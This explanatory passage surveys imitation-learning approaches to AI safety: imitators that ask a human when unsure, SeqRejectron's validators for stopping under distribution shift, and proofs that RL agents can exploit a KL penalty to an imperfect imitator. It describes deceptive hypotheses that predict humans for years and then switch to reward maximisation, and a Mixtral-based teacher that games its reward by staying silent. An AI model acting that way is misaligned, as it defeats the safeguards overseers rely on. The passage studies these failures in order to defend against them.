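A designer can also try to make the third premise unnecessary by having the imitator act only when it is sure what the human would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that does this. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the human's policy, each with a probability that it updates whenever it sees the human act. At every decision it takes these steps:

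1. Rank the hypotheses from most to least probable. Keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and those above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and ask the human to decide with whatever probability is left over.

If $\Pi_\alpha$ is the set of remaining hypotheses and $h$ is everything that has happened so far, then

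$$\hat\pi(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_\alpha}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid h),$$

where $\theta$ is the chance of asking. Suppose one hypothesis is that a driver would brake with a probability of 0.9 and continue with 0.1, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with a probability of 0.6, continues with 0.1, and asks with 0.3.

Let $w$ be the probability that the imitator initially gives to the human's true policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the true policy stays among the remaining hypotheses forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. As long as it does, the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives to an action can't be higher than the human's own, so the imitator never chooses an action that the human would never take.

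*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post introducing the work, presents this as a limit on what a mesa-optimizer could achieve. A deceptive hypothesis might predict the human perfectly for years. But when it predicts an action the human would never take, its prediction differs from the true policy's, and the imitator queries the human instead.

The imitator should need to ask less and less. Over an unlimited lifetime, with $|\mathcal A|$ available actions, the expected sum of the cubed chances of asking satisfies

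$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\right]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

In practice, this bound is very weak. With two actions, $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, the guarantee holds with 99% probability, but the right-hand side is about $5\times10^{15}$. The imitator could query the demonstrator at every decision for longer than anyone could use it and still satisfy the bound.

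In a simulation, the imitator needed far less help. It took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three demanding clients, and it started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent's habits. Over 20 runs, it asked the agent for help with roughly 4% of the requests, an average of 487 per run. The clients would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, but none quit.

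A second theorem shows that events the human would cause only very rarely remain unlikely with the imitator in charge, but this bound is weak too. With the numbers above and 1,000 decisions, it is uninformative unless the human's own chance of causing the event is below about one in $10^{7{,}000{,}000}$. The useful guarantee is therefore the one about things the human would never do.

This method needs an expert available while the learner acts, as DAgger does. But unlike the simplest form of DAgger, it hands the decision to the expert before acting and never needs to restart the task after a failure, which matters if a serious mistake could be impossible to recover from.

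Its guarantee requires the human's true policy to be on the list of hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is unrealistic in many settings. The designer also has to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. The calculation is intractable with a list broad enough to describe real people.

### Stopping when conditions change

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, designed an imitator for the more specific case where the environment changes after training. The imitator has ordinary demonstrations from the old environment. From the new one, it has recordings of the situations the expert met but not of the expert's actions, like dashcam footage from another city with no record of the steering. It must rarely stop in the old environment, and in the new one it must do about as well as the expert until it stops.

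Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, first finds the policies that agree with all the demonstrations and picks one to act. It then uses the recordings from the new environment to select a few others, called *validators*, that would reveal a problem in time. The learner stops as soon as a validator would act differently. If the expert acts partly at random, the learner instead adds up the differences between its action probabilities and the validators', and stops when the total exceeds a limit.

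For any rival explanation of the expert's behavior, a set of at most 20 validators can ensure that, on average, the learner would stop too late on no more than 5% of recorded test runs, however long the task is. The complete guarantee needs much more data than ordinary behavior cloning. With 1,000 candidate policies, a million recordings of each kind limit the chance of an unnecessary stop to about 10% and the loss before stopping to about 10% of the maximum.

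Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated tasks, with an expert who took over whenever the learner stopped. The table shows how much this version narrowed the gap between ordinary behavior cloning and the expert in the changed environment.

| Task | Change | Share of the gap closed | Runs with a stop in the old environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
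| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Walking robot | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Part of this improvement comes from the expert's actions after taking over, and nothing limits how often the learner stops in the new environment. Except on the pendulum, simpler stopping rules did about as well, so the experiments support stopping in general more than this way of choosing validators. The method also missed some changes, such as a single shove to the walking robot at the start. Stopping recovered none of the gap in that case because the later situations looked like those in training.

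Stopping helps only if stopping is safe or an expert can take over in time. The method also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment. No such recordings can exist for the situation that matters most to Cohen and Hutter's argument, in which an AI has more power than any human has had.

### Systems trained beyond imitation

Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to the leading language models of 2026 only until reinforcement learning begins. Once training rewards results, a model may score higher by doing something no human would do.

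Developers often penalize a reinforcement learning agent for moving too far from the original imitator, as measured by the learner-first divergence. If the imitator were a perfect copy of the human, this would be a strong safeguard, because any action the human would never take would carry an infinite penalty. But an imperfect imitator gives some probability to such actions, so the penalty is finite and the agent can exploit them.

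*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that the problem remains even if the imitator is an ideal predictor using Solomonoff induction, which favors shorter programs. Suppose something simple happens for the first time. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that agrees with it up to this event and then switches to maximizing reward. No demonstration can rule out the switch, because none includes the event. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the predictor must give the switching version about a millionth as much weight as the original. The agent can then maximize reward from then on while diverging from the predictor by a total of at most about 20 bits, however long it runs. More demonstrations help only extremely slowly, because there is always some other simple event that hasn't happened yet.

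They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a freely available language model. An agent that started as a copy of Mixtral played a teacher and earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student replied with nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent added almost no more.

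With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. That budget lets a policy concentrate on behavior that has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. Another language model judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. The silent teacher was useless rather than dangerous, and the experiment didn't test whether the policies that earn the most reward are usually simple. But it shows that an agent can stay close to an imitator, by the usual measure, and still behave unlike the people the imitator learned from.

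The proposed remedy is to penalize the agent for diverging from the imitator that asks for help. As long as the human's true policy remains on the imitator's list of candidates, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the human. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical approximation, and an agent trained this way would sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting.

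Training that consists entirely of imitation can fall outside the argument too. When developers fine-tune a student on a stronger language model's answers, the expert isn't a human, so the first premise doesn't apply. If reinforcement learning has given the stronger model a dangerous habit, a faithful student will copy it.

Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning agents, so that strict rules for those agents don't burden safer systems. In 2026, such an exemption would cover few of the most capable language models.
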